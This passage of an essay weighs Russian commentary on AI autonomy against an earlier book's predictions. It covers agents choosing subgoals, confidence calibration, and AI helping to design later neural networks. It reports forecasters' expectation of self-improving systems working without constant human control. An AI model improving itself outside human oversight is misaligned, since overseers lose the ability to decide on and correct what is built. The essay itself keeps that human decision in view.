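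Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI systems at ITMO University in St Petersburg, holds a similar view to Vedyakhin's on autonomy. In October 2026 he told RuNews24 that AI could already solve wide-ranging problems, devise strategies and outdo people in breadth of knowledge. He nevertheless thought people were far from being able to hand it full control of complex systems, because models still invent facts and don't set goals. His reservations are about whether to trust AI, and his description of its abilities comes close to granting that general AI, as the book defined it, exists.

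The claim that AI "doesn't set goals" also needs qualifying. An agent told to buy steel at a good price sets smaller goals to serve the one a person chose, because it has to decide which suppliers to approach, what to offer first and when to walk away. The agent has no purpose of its own, and it is hard to see why a bank would want to give it one. The book treated having such a purpose as something AI had yet to achieve. Whether AI should have one now looks more like a decision for the people who build and use it, and most of the practical risk lies in the smaller goals that agents already choose.

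The book's predictions about introspection are the hardest to check, because the authors never specified what they would count as introspection. The forecasters are more specific: under "reasoning and reflection", they ask for models that check their own conclusions and estimate how reliable they are. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. They can also train a second model to spot the first one's errors. Engineers can measure these abilities, which don't require a self-image or an inner life.

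The book suggested that general AI might optimise the algorithms behind its own thinking. By 2025 a related practice had become part of ordinary research. The forecasters report that researchers now use large language models to propose and assess new neural network designs, so AI helps to improve its own foundations. They also expect progress to speed up with systems that can improve themselves without constant human control. Proposing a design for a later model differs from rewriting one's own algorithms, because people can decide whether to build and train the new model. GigaAgent might be a closer case, but the AI Alliance doesn't explain in its press release what the agent changes about itself.
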